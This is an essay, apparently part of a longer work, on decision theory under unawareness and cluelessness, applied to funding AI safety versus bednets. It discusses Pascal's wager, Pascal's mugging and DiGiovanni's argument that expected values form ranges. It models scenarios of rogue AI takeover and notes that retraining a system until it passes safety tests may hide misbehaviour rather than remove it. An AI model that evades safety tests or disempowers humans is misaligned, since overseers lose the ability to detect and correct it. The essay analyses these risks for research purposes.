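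This is a small sample, and DiGiovanni chose the cases because the sign seemed to flip. To estimate how often that happens, we would need to know how many plans people had examined. Four reversals would be alarming among ten plans but not among four hundred. People are also less likely to remember a newly noticed reason to think that a plan works, because it is less interesting than a reversal. Most of these cases are arguments that a plan may have backfired, and nobody has measured the result.

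The selection could also hide reversals, since nobody can list the plans whose harm went unnoticed. DiGiovanni's conclusion does not depend on an exact rate. In everyday life, people can ignore what they have not thought of because they have solved many similar problems and seen the results. They have no such record of success in steering the far future, so the funder has good reason to doubt that d is close to zero. But she cannot tell from this whether d is positive or negative, because a discovery can also reveal benefits, as it seemed to in the extinction case.

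Slovic and colleagues cite research that measured the effects of dams and levees. These make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than it was before the dams. Planners who considered only how often the river would flood would have predicted that correctly but missed the increase in losses.

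### Forecasts of AI progress

Few writers on AI risk have estimated how much their list leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The Precipice* (2020), which gives a one-in-thirty chance that unforeseen risks of human origin will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century. Ord gave the same chance to engineered pandemics and one in ten to AI that does not share human aims, and estimated the total risk from all sources at one in six.

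If the funder gave C Ord's probability of one in thirty, the threshold for d would be about −0.029, which allows for much more unlisted harm than her 0.2 does. But Ord's figure covers only unforeseen catastrophes, and C also includes unforeseen futures that turn out well or moderately badly, so C's probability should be higher. It is also hard to see how anyone could check Ord's figure, since the century will happen only once.

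Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and most of the recent ones were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world affairs, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

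Forecasts were furthest off on famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Forecasts over shorter periods have also underestimated AI progress. A January prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete during 2026 already looked far too conservative by early March, as its author admits in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

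Each of these outcomes was listed, in the sense that someone had written a question about it, but the forecasters gave it too low a probability or too late a date. The funder would correct such a mistake by changing numbers in the listed rows of her table. If faster progress persuaded her that the chance of a takeover was 20% instead of 10%, and the programme still removed a hundredth of it, the threshold for d would move from −0.004 to −0.008. Todd's results could therefore strengthen her case for the programme, but they are not evidence that she should raise the probability of C.

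The two kinds of error can be connected, because a person may give an outcome a low probability when she hasn't thought of how it could happen. Todd's explanations mostly concern possibilities he had considered. He had wondered whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and settled on a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also suspected that AI might be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving problems with known answers. He comes closer to describing an oversight when he says he had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 10% to 20% on a test can take no more progress than a rise from 2% to 4%.

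AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters when they are given a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. These results do not show whether AI systems would write a fuller list of possible futures than people would, because each question already names the outcome.

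A person could not sensibly estimate the probability of all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, but Alexander notes that an AI system could do it for a modest sum. The funder would then have a much more detailed table, though it would still contain only combinations of factors that a person or an AI system had already named.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game called Freeciv to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of an action. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. They could also use the game to test how much a list of possibilities leaves out. They would ask people and AI systems to list what might happen, play the game many times, and count the outcomes each list missed. Listing outcomes in a game would probably be easier than the funder's problem, because the rules stay the same and players can read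 them in advance.

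## The many-gods objection and whether unlisted possibilities cancel out

Leaving possibilities off the list would not change the comparison between options if the omitted possibilities favoured each option equally. In the funder's example, the unlisted difference, d, would then be zero, and the programme would keep its advantage of 0.0008. Philosophers first argued about this kind of balance when discussing Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. Critics objected that the wager considered only one god.

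### Pascal's wager and the gods it leaves out

Blaise Pascal argued that belief is the better bet even for someone who thinks that God probably does not exist. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, sets out the argument as a table. In the version below, f is the finite value of an ordinary life, and an unbeliever who turns out to be wrong gets nothing after death. (Pasternack also allows for hell, worth −∞.)

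| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | +∞ | f |
| Do not believe | 0 | f |

If God exists with probability p, believing has an expected value of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f, which is infinite for any p above zero. Not believing has an expected value of (1 − p) × f, which is finite, so everyone should believe.

In the eighteenth century, Diderot and Voltaire objected that there is more than one god to bet on. Later critics invented gods to make the point, including some who want people to reject religion. Adding a god of that kind gives a third column:

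| | Pascal's God exists | A god who rewards only unbelievers exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | +∞ | 0 | f |
| Do not believe | 0 | +∞ | f |

Both rows now have an infinite expected value, so the table no longer favours belief. This holds even if Pascal's God is a million times as probable as the rival, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan defends the wager by arguing that people may ignore a god who has no living religious tradition behind it, just as they ignore the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge. Generations of believers have examined the traditional gods but not the invented ones. Jordan's argument requires people to ignore the invented gods completely, because their infinite rewards would still count in the calculation if people merely thought them improbable.

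Pasternack replies that tradition carries little weight with unbelievers, whom the wager is meant to persuade. Earlier generations may have been as intelligent as we are, but they knew less, and they also believed that demons spread disease. By Jordan's standard, the first Christians should have dismissed Christianity, because it had no tradition yet.

Pasternack tries instead to exclude the invented gods by using only what a person already assumes when she makes a wager:

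- A trickster god gives out heaven on a whim, so nobody can fill in the table.
- A god who saves everyone is a wasted bet, because the reward comes whatever one does.
- A god who deceives people about everything would give them reason to distrust the calculation that led them to bet on him.
- A god who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors can be understood in two ways. If slippers really matter that much, people are so wrong about value that they cannot trust their own judgement of what is worth having. If slippers don't matter, the universe is unjust, and Pasternack follows Kant in holding that practical reasoning presupposes a just one.

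The last argument works only if Kant was right, and Pasternack admits that the whole defence is incomplete. More generally, the defence shows at most that nobody can sensibly bet on one of these gods. Such a god might still exist and punish people for betting on another. For example, Pasternack excludes a god who forbids wagering, because nobody could bet on that god without breaking the rule. But if that god exists, everyone who accepts Pascal's wager loses.

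Likewise, a future in which the funder's programme backfires lowers the programme's expected value even if she does not bet on that future. But Pasternack's point about the god who saves everyone does apply to her, because an unlisted future that turns out the same whatever she does adds nothing to d.

Jordan's idea that some gods deserve more credence than others becomes much more useful when the rewards are finite. Suppose each heaven is worth 1,000,000, Pascal's God has a probability of 0.01 and the rival has a probability of 0.0001. Believing in Pascal's God then gains 10,000 in expectation and forgoes only 100 from the rival.

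### Finite stakes and many muggers

Finite stakes also cause problems. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he does not get it. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. The stranger's number is far larger, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. If a hypothesis loses probability only in proportion to the complexity of its description, naming such a number raises the stakes far more than it lowers the probability that the threat is real.

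Yudkowsky thinks the many-gods objection easily answers Pascal's wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and one can argue that they cancel. When the mugger threatens a finite but enormous number of deaths, the slightest difference between the probabilities on each side would outweigh everything else. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether there is a difference. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely instead of less. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. A third replied that this is true of ordinary people, but the mugger is either lying or not an ordinary person.

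Nick Bostrom later turned the threat into a promise. In his version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and says he will return with a reward large enough to make up for any doubt. Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. Pascal first says that his credence will fall as the promise grows, so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day of bliss. The mugger replies that his boss can arrange for huge numbers of others to make the same promise. Pascal can lower his credences again, but he admits that he is choosing them to get the answer he wants.

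Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss in return for his wallet. The expected gain is 100 days of bliss, which is worth far more to him than the 10 livres in the wallet. But someone else in the alley might give Pascal the same reward for refusing. Pascal had not considered this "many muggers" possibility, and it seems no less likely to him than the mugger's story.

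Hiller and Hasan conclude that a person may discount a possibility that someone has just brought to her attention if two conditions hold:

1. There is a matching possibility on the side of the other option, which she had not included in her calculation.
2. As far as she can tell, the two have the same probability and the same value, so they cancel.

If the new possibility is really a series of possibilities, she must be able to pair each one with a counterpart. The size of the probability does not matter in itself.

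The rule gives sensible results in their other cases. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and an even slighter chance of making it better, so a driver can't ignore them. The mugger might also knock Pascal out, and we can divide that risk into trillions of tiny risks, one for each quadrillionth of a second. Pascal still can't ignore them, because walking away reduces each one and no opposing possibility offsets the reduction. By contrast, he can ignore the possibilities that his wallet will grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if he hands it over, or into his own sink if he keeps it.

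The mugger's promise is a harder test than the flying wallet, because the mugger has said what he will do. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that he does not have them. This is convincing, but it makes a reward less likely whether or not Pascal pays, and it does not show that a being who had the powers and made this promise would be exactly as likely to reward a refusal. If payment were 1% more likely than refusal to bring the reward, paying would be worth an extra day of bliss, which is probably worth more than 10 livres. Their stranger concedes that Pascal should perhaps accept if the two sides do not balance.

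### How exact the balance has to be

A simpler example shows how sensitive such a balance is. One outcome is worth 1,000,000 and the opposite outcome is worth −1,000,000:

| Probability of the gain | Probability of the loss | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.001001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 200 |
| 0.0009 | 0.0011 | −200 |

In the third row, the gain contributes 1,100 and the loss subtracts 900. Most people would describe both probabilities as about one in a thousand, but the difference between them leaves a net value of 200. Unequal values have the same effect. If both probabilities are 0.001, a gain of 1,200,000 and a loss of 1,000,000 also leave a net value of 200.

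More generally, suppose that outcomes worth +V and −V have probabilities p and q, and that an ordinary benefit worth b is also at stake. The large outcomes contribute V(p − q), so they can outweigh the ordinary benefit unless p and q differ by less than b/V. If b is 1, that limit is one in a million when V is 1,000,000, and one in 10^24 when V is 10^24. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so anyone who says the large outcomes cancel needs an argument that p and q are equal which doesn't rely on estimating each separately.

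The AI safety funder needs less precision than Pascal, because her listed gain and the unlisted effects are on the same scale. Suppose that, if C is true, the programme has a 5% chance of turning a future worth 0 into one worth 1 and a 5% chance of doing the reverse, so d is zero. If the chances are instead 4.7% and 5.2%, d is −0.005, which is below her threshold of −0.004, and the programme becomes the worse option. She can tolerate an imbalance towards harm of less than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who values bednets only for the lives they save now, but admits they might also affect the whole future, has far less room for error.

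### Safety work that causes the harm it aims to prevent

A critic can construct mirror images of the case for AI safety, in which the safety programme causes the takeover it was meant to prevent. In a crude version, a superintelligence that would have left people alone kills them because they tried to control it. If the critic can say only that this story is possible, it deserves about as much credence as the purple-slipper god. Better versions rely on familiar motives and incentives.

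The first concerns the decision to release an AI system. Suppose that without the programme there is a 50% chance that a company releases a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it, and a 20% chance of a takeover if it does. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, as in the funder's example. The programme makes the system a little safer, lowering the 20% to 19.8%. If the company's plans stay the same, the total falls to 9.9%. But the improvement may also reassure the company's managers. If it raises the chance of release from 50% to 51%, the total becomes:

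0.51 × 0.198 = 0.10098

The programme now raises the risk of a takeover by about 0.1 percentage points, almost exactly as much as it was supposed to lower it. Raising the chance of release by just over half a percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit. Levees can increase the risk of flood damage in the same way.

In a second mirror image, developers retrain a system until it passes the programme's safety tests. This could make the system safe, but it could also remove only the misbehaviour that the tests detect, and the developers would then trust a dangerous system that they would otherwise have watched closely. In a third, the programme persuades the most careful company to slow down, and a less careful rival builds superintelligence first.

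These stories do not meet Hiller and Hasan's conditions for discounting. The funder has no reason to think that the chance of reassuring managers exactly matches the chance of making the system safer, since the two depend on different facts. She therefore has to estimate both chances instead of assuming they cancel out, and the programme may come out well ahead. Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some of the tiny risks to future people in longtermist arguments do have symmetrical counterparts, but they leave their reasons for another occasion.

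Defenders of AI safety work can fairly object to the comparison with Pascal's mugging. The mugger's story has no support except his word, and its probability is tiny by any standard. There are specific arguments that AI is dangerous, and many well-informed people put the chance of an AI takeover at around 10%. People ordinarily take precautions against much smaller risks. Airlines, for example, train pilots to handle engine failures that most of them will never experience.

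This reply is a good reason to take the danger seriously. It supports a particular remedy less directly, because the funder needs to know how much her programme changes the risk, and in which direction, and evidence of a greater danger does not show that. If the chance of a takeover after release were 40% instead of 20%, the total risk in the release example would be 20% without the programme and 0.51 × 0.396 = 20.2% with it. Doubling the danger would double both the harm the programme does by reassuring managers and the benefit it would have if their plans stayed the same.

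Greaves and MacAskill's test of their argument does not address this gap, because even their most pessimistic figures assume the spending does some good. DiGiovanni objects that they greatly understate how easily an attempt to help could backfire.

More specific evidence could count against some of the mirror images. For example, the first would be much weaker if the funder learned that commercial pressure would set the release date regardless of the test results.

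### Simple and complex cluelessness

A person is clueless about two options if she has no justified view on which has the better total consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes cases where an action's unforeseen effects cancel in expectation from cases where they do not.

Someone stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This delays them, and everyone whose journey they affect, by a few seconds. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises which egg that evening, and so which child is born. That child's actions affect which other children are born, and one of them may become a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Effects like these will almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

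G. E. Moore (1903) and J. J. C. Smart (1973) suggested that the effects of an action fade over time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks this is implausible, because the number of people whose existence depends on the action grows with each generation. The actual effects don't cancel out either. If each effect is like a coin toss that adds or subtracts 1, the total is typically about 8 away from zero after 100 tosses and about 80 away after 10,000. So someone who knew all the consequences would find that helping had been the worse choice about half the time.

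In expected value, though, every story in which helping the woman leads to the dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which walking past her does. The person deciding whether to help has no reason to believe one more than the other, so she should give them equal credence, and their effects on the expected value of helping cancel exactly. This is simple cluelessness, and Greaves thinks it gives no reason to hesitate over helping.

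The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The philosopher James Lenman and many others reject the principle because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If a book is either red or not red, the principle gives red a probability of a half, but if the possibilities are ten different colours, it gives red a tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. People rely on something like the principle when they expect a coin to land heads half the time or analyse medical trials without favouring a result in advance. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but finds it obvious that it applies to two stories that differ only in which action they start from.

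A person faces complex cluelessness when she has some reasons to expect one option's unforeseen consequences to be substantially better, other reasons to expect the other option's to be substantially better, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets. Saving a child's life makes the population larger at first, but a fall in child mortality may also lead parents to have fewer children. There are arguments both for and against a larger population. Outside funding for health care might also make governments less inclined to provide it themselves. The argument that the world has too many people does not mirror the argument that it has too few, so the person cannot cancel one against the other. No plausible principle requires her to give a claim a credence of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

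The AI safety programme has effects of both kinds. Two people might meet at one of its conferences and have a grandchild who becomes a dictator, but they might equally have met elsewhere without it, so the funder can ignore this possibility. The programme's effects on release dates, tests and the race between companies create complex cluelessness, because each has a specific argument behind it and none has an exact counterpart.

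Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should trouble anyone. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either the discomfort about charity is excessive or her three conditions do not fully explain it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a person choosing a job can learn from others who made similar choices and can often change her mind later, whereas nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

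### The claim that d is zero

Somebody has described each of the effects discussed so far. The funder's catch-all covers effects that nobody has described, so it seems a better candidate for simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary of the unawareness argument also titled *Cluelessness*, attributes the view that unlisted effects cancel in expectation to MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares. On this view, even if we have not thought of most of the consequences of our actions, we do not know whether those consequences are good or bad overall, so we should treat the good and the bad as balancing. In that case, d is zero and the programme's expected gain is 0.0008.

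The programme may still do enormous good or harm in ways nobody has imagined. The claim is only that this possibility doesn't favour either option in advance. Nor does the claim have to be exactly right, because the funder's ranking stays the same as long as d is above −0.004. MacAskill and Soares could therefore be slightly wrong about the balance without this changing the decision.

But the claim extends Greaves's reasoning beyond the cases where it is most convincing. In the old woman's case, one can state both stories and see that they match. Hiller and Hasan also ask for a counterpart to each possibility. The funder cannot pair off the contents of C because she cannot describe them. She can say only that she does not know which option they favor, which was also true of the arguments about population.

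DiGiovanni objects that each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. Suppose the funder begins by thinking it equally likely that the unlisted considerations are mostly harmful, making d −0.01, or mostly beneficial, making it 0.01. Her expected d is zero. She then notices a way in which the programme could backfire. If she had a 60% chance of noticing a harm first in the harmful case and a 40% chance in the beneficial case, she should now give the harmful case a probability of 0.6. Her expected d becomes:

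0.6 × (−0.01) + 0.4 × 0.01 = −0.002

With c still at 0.2, the programme's expected gain has halved to 0.0004, even before she counts the harm she noticed. If the chances had been 75% and 25%, d would be −0.005 and the programme would be the worse option.

This does not show that she was wrong to start with d at zero. She might just as easily have noticed a benefit first, which would have moved d to 0.002, and the average of the two results is zero. In general, a person who expects to learn something can't predict which way it will move her expected value, because if she could, she would have moved it already. So it is no objection to assuming a balance now that future discoveries will upset it.

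The objection is stronger when it concerns discoveries the funder has already made. She knows about levees, and about the possibility that early warnings helped to start the companies that now build advanced AI. She also has evidence on the other side, since competent people who try to prevent a harm probably succeed more often than they make it worse. If all of this bears on d, she can no longer keep d at zero just because she doesn't know which way unlisted possibilities point. The evidence would have to happen to balance, and she has no reason to expect that.

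A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary welcomed this conclusion, arguing that if discoveries show which way an estimate is biased, one can correct the estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries suggest corrections in different directions, and that not knowing how to combine those corrections is different from having none to make.

In a different model, the funder knows that C contains five harms and five benefits of equal size. Noticing one of the harms would move it onto her list and leave four harms and five benefits in C, so d would rise. In the earlier model, noticing a harm made d fall, because it was evidence about an unknown mixture. The real situation may combine the two effects, and she doesn't know in what proportion.

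DiGiovanni's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that d is zero by default, whatever one has learned. It does not show that d is negative or, by itself, rule out a careful judgement that d is close to zero. To conclude that the programme cannot be ranked, DiGiovanni must also show that settling on a single figure for d would be unreasonable and that the range of reasonable figures extends below −0.004.

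One could also leave out the unlisted effects without claiming that they cancel. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, recommends preferring simple, robust arguments to complicated, fragile ones and not searching for more elaborate considerations. This would exclude the conference that leads to a dictator, but not the best mirror images, because "safer systems will reassure managers, who will release them sooner" is about as simple as the argument for the programme.

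Even someone who sets d to zero has to include those mirror images, because they are no longer unlisted. In the same summary, DiGiovanni notes that Carl Shulman, Matthew Adelstein and Joe Carlsmith have argued that efforts to reduce existential risk still look best after accounting for many far-fetched considerations. DiGiovanni thinks this case needs to be made much more carefully.

To start with the release example, suppose the funder thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the programme would raise the probability of release from 50% to 51%, and that otherwise it would leave it unchanged. If her list is complete, the expected gain is then 0.75 × 0.001 − 0.25 × 0.00098, or about 0.0005 instead of 0.001. If she allows for C and sets d at zero, the programme is still better by 0.0004. But the threshold for d has moved from −0.004 to −0.002, so she has half as much room for error about everything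 else.

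## Expected value as a range: the argument that AI safety work cannot be ranked

The funder's decision depends on d, which she cannot measure. So far she has tried single values for it, including zero, but DiGiovanni argues that she has no good reason to settle on any one of them. If she keeps every value that her evidence allows, the programme's expected gain becomes a range. If that range includes both losses and gains, she cannot say that the programme is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as doing nothing.

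### Beliefs as a set of probability functions

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) introduces such ranges by asking whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it might come too early, while AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much from them. Unused computing power could build up during the pause and cause a jump in progress afterwards. Careful developers might also obey the pause while reckless ones carry on.

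Someone who has thought hard about all this may think that neither side is stronger without thinking that they are equally strong. If forced to answer, she would say that a pause lowers the risk, but the answer would feel arbitrary. Her state of mind can be described by a representor, which is a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose the functions in her set give "a pause would lower the risk" probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7. She counts one proposition as at least as likely as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability. Some of her functions put the probability that a pause would lower the risk below 0.5 and others put it above, so she suspends judgement about whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk than not.

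She may expect the range to remain however long she thinks, so it is not a margin of error around a figure she would eventually reach. It also doesn't mean that the two sides balance, because then any small piece of evidence would be enough to favour one side. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter in favour of a pause, whose signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000. If she gives the signatories' opinion some weight, every probability in her set should go up a little, perhaps to between 0.41 and 0.71. The functions still give conflicting answers, so she still suspends judgement.

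The ends of the range are arbitrary as well, since she could hardly justify choosing 0.4 over 0.38. DiGiovanni accepts this but replies that any exact description of beliefs as vague as hers will involve some arbitrary choices, and that a range involves fewer than a single number.

Suppose the AI safety funder's representor lets d range from −0.01 to 0.01, and the probability of C is still 0.2. Her total, 0.0008 + 0.2d, then ranges from −0.0012 to 0.0028. DiGiovanni uses a rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every function in the set. By that rule, neither option is better. But if d could only range from −0.003 to 0.01, the total would range from 0.0002 to 0.0028, and the programme would be better even though she still did not know d. A representor therefore makes the programme impossible to rank only if it is wide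 enough for the total to be either positive or negative.

### Four steps to a set of expected values

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) turns this into a four-step method for comparing options, called unawareness-inclusive expected value.

1. List the hypotheses one can think of, and add the catch-all. A short list might have three: a misaligned superintelligence takes over, one aligned with fairly benevolent people does, or one aligned with fairly malevolent people does.
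2. Split each hypothesis into finer cases. After taking over, a misaligned superintelligence might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1% of it to humans.
3. Give each finer case a single value. Then collect all the probability functions over these cases that the evidence allows, given each option.
4. Calculate each option's expected value on every one of those functions. The result is a set of numbers:

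UEV(A) = { Σ P(w | A) × V(w), for every P in the representor }

Here w stands for a more specific case. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other 0.1. One function in DiGiovanni's illustration gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a takeover is worth 0.02 on average. Another reverses the weights, which raises the average to 0.08. The range would remain even if the person knew the exact probability of a takeover, because she still would not know what kind of takeover to expect.

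The finer cases are still rough, because nobody can describe a complete future in advance. DiGiovanni concedes that their exact values are arbitrary too, but defends the method as the least bad way to make a vague state of mind precise enough to calculate with.

Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose doing nothing has an expected value anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and the programme anywhere from 0.301 to 0.901. If the programme is ahead by 0.001 on every function, it is the better option. A person can therefore be very unsure how good the future will be and still know which option improves it. To establish that the two options cannot be ranked, DiGiovanni has to show that the programme is better than doing nothing on some functions and worse on others.

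### The AI safety case study

DiGiovanni tries to show this for AI control research. The model assumes that civilisation may soon settle into one of a few lasting states, and that the research matters mainly because it changes how likely each state is. In three of these states, whoever is in charge colonises space: AI systems that have disempowered humanity ("rogue AI"), benevolent humans or malevolent humans. A fourth category covers everything else.

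| Future | Change in its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent human control | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent human control | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Control research might increase the probability of rogue AI by making AI companies complacent, speeding up the development of more capable systems, or drawing people away from more useful safety work. The ranges of value overlap because it is unclear how humans and AI systems would differ in how they reflect on their values or cooperate with others. "Other" includes futures in which nobody from Earth colonises space but aliens might.

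This example uses one set of changes from within these ranges and two valuations of the futures, which differ only in the value of benevolent human control.

| Future | Change in probability | Value, first version | Contribution | Value, second version | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
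| Malevolent | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

In both versions, the research works as intended and cuts the probability of rogue AI by two percentage points. It is beneficial in the first but harmful in the second, because in that version a future run by benevolent humans is worth less than one run by rogue AI. DiGiovanni would say that the research lacks outcome robustness, meaning that achieving its immediate aim might not make the future better.

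Research can also fail to achieve its aim, or achieve it with side effects that outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni says such research lacks implementation robustness. In a second pair of calculations, a future under rogue AI is worth 0 and the "other" futures are worth 0.5. If the research lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.005, the total is +0.0005. If it raises that probability by 0.005 at the expense of the other futures, the total is −0.0045. In a third pair, the research lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.002 in both calculations. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to futures in which benevolent humans take over. It is −0.0003 if most of it goes instead to other futures, valued at −0.2, such as a great-power war with new weapons.

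DiGiovanni says that the numbers in this model are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The table therefore shows only what follows if all of these ranges are reasonable, which a critic can question. It is not evidence that control research might do harm.

The second calculation in the first pair sets the value of benevolent human control at 0.2, the lowest in its range, but any value below 1.42 would also give a negative total. Someone could value such a future at 1.4, twice the 0.7 given to one under rogue AI, and still get a negative total, because nearly half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to other futures that are worth nothing. Ruling out complacency would not guarantee a positive total either. Five of the six calculations assume that the research makes rogue AI less likely, and two of those five give negative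 totals.

The model's weakest assumption, which DiGiovanni adopts for simplicity, is that the ranges are independent. Any value in one can then be combined with any value in another. But reasons for valuing one future highly often apply to others. Someone who thinks that a rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 because it would contain many happy minds should probably expect a benevolent human future to contain many too, and so should not combine 0.7 with 0.2. Linking the values would narrow the range of totals. DiGiovanni invites more detailed models that would allow a comparison, and adding these links would be a good place to start.

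### An unfair sample of possibilities

A table with more rows would still need a catch-all. DiGiovanni argues that the possibilities that occur to people are not a fair sample, so the funder cannot assume that the ones she has missed resemble the ones she has noticed. Besides eagerness and caution, people's interests and their friends' conversations affect what they notice. In a small community such as effective altruism, the founders' early concerns shape what later members look for, and members copy one another's views. Nobody can check what happens in distant parts of the universe. All this could bias people towards either reasons for acting or reasons against it.

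Suppose the funder has noticed six ways in which her programme might help and four in which it might backfire, all of similar size. To estimate d, she assumes that it would be 0.05 if every unlisted consideration favoured the programme, −0.05 if every one counted against it, and in proportion for any mixture. The answer depends on how she came to notice the ten:

| How she notices considerations | Share of unlisted considerations that favour the programme | d | Total |
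|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to notice both kinds | 60% | 0.010 | +0.0028 |
| Twice as likely to notice a benefit | 43% | −0.007 | −0.0006 |
| Twice as likely to notice a harm | 75% | 0.025 | +0.0058 |

In the second row, she was twice as likely to notice a benefit as a harm, so the six benefits and four harms she noticed imply an underlying ratio of three benefits to four harms. She has no records that show which row applies to her. She has specific evidence of biases in both directions but does not know how strong they are, so she cannot assume that they average out.

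She could narrow the range by paying critics to spend as long looking for ways the programme might backfire as its supporters spend looking for benefits. Her total becomes negative only if she is at least 1.8 times as likely to notice a benefit as a harm, so the critics' search would give her some reason to reject the second row. She would still be assuming that the considerations nobody finds resemble the ones people find.

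### The argument in three premises

DiGiovanni (2026) summarizes the argument in three premises about impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time.

- Normative premise: to prefer one action to another because of its total consequences, a person must expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
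- Conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting that verdict to favour either action, or to be a tie. She should not assign each action a precise expected value, and she should not always force herself to make a best guess.
- Empirical premise: because of unawareness, our understanding of the consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

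It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. This applies to bednets as well as AI safety, so it gives the funder no reason to move her money from one to the other. Other values, such as rules against lying and compassion for people nearby, can still matter and guide her choices, and she may fund the programme because of them.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for criticisms of the argument, and its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) page lists the selected entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the three judges withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni; Jesse Clifton, who had supplied key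 points of the argument; and Andreas Mogensen, who had defended a similar conclusion in 2020.

On 1 September DiGiovanni published a list of clarifications, several of which make the premises less demanding than some entrants had thought. One entrant had imagined an idealised self who could calculate how a tossed coin would land, while we could only say that heads has a probability of a half. DiGiovanni explains that the normative premise requires only an expectation of the idealised verdict, which can be rough, and not knowledge of it. If a person has exactly as much reason to think the verdict will be a gain of any given size as a loss of that size, she should expect zero.

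DiGiovanni claims that there are strong altruistic reasons both for and against funding an AI safety programme, and no justified way to tell which are stronger. The mere possibility of an unnoticed harm would not be enough to support this claim.

### How wide the range can reasonably be

Greaves and MacAskill accept that someone might use a representor, but deny that a reasonable one would undermine their case. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they say they don't think any reasonable representor contains a function on which $100 spent on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives. Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same sum, so if Greaves and MacAskill are right, AI safety work avoids the ranking problem.

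This claim implies that every function on which the spending does more harm than good is unreasonable, because such a function gives a figure below zero and therefore below 0.001. But even the most pessimistic figures offered in support of the claim are based on the assumption that the spending does some good, so they cannot rule such functions out.

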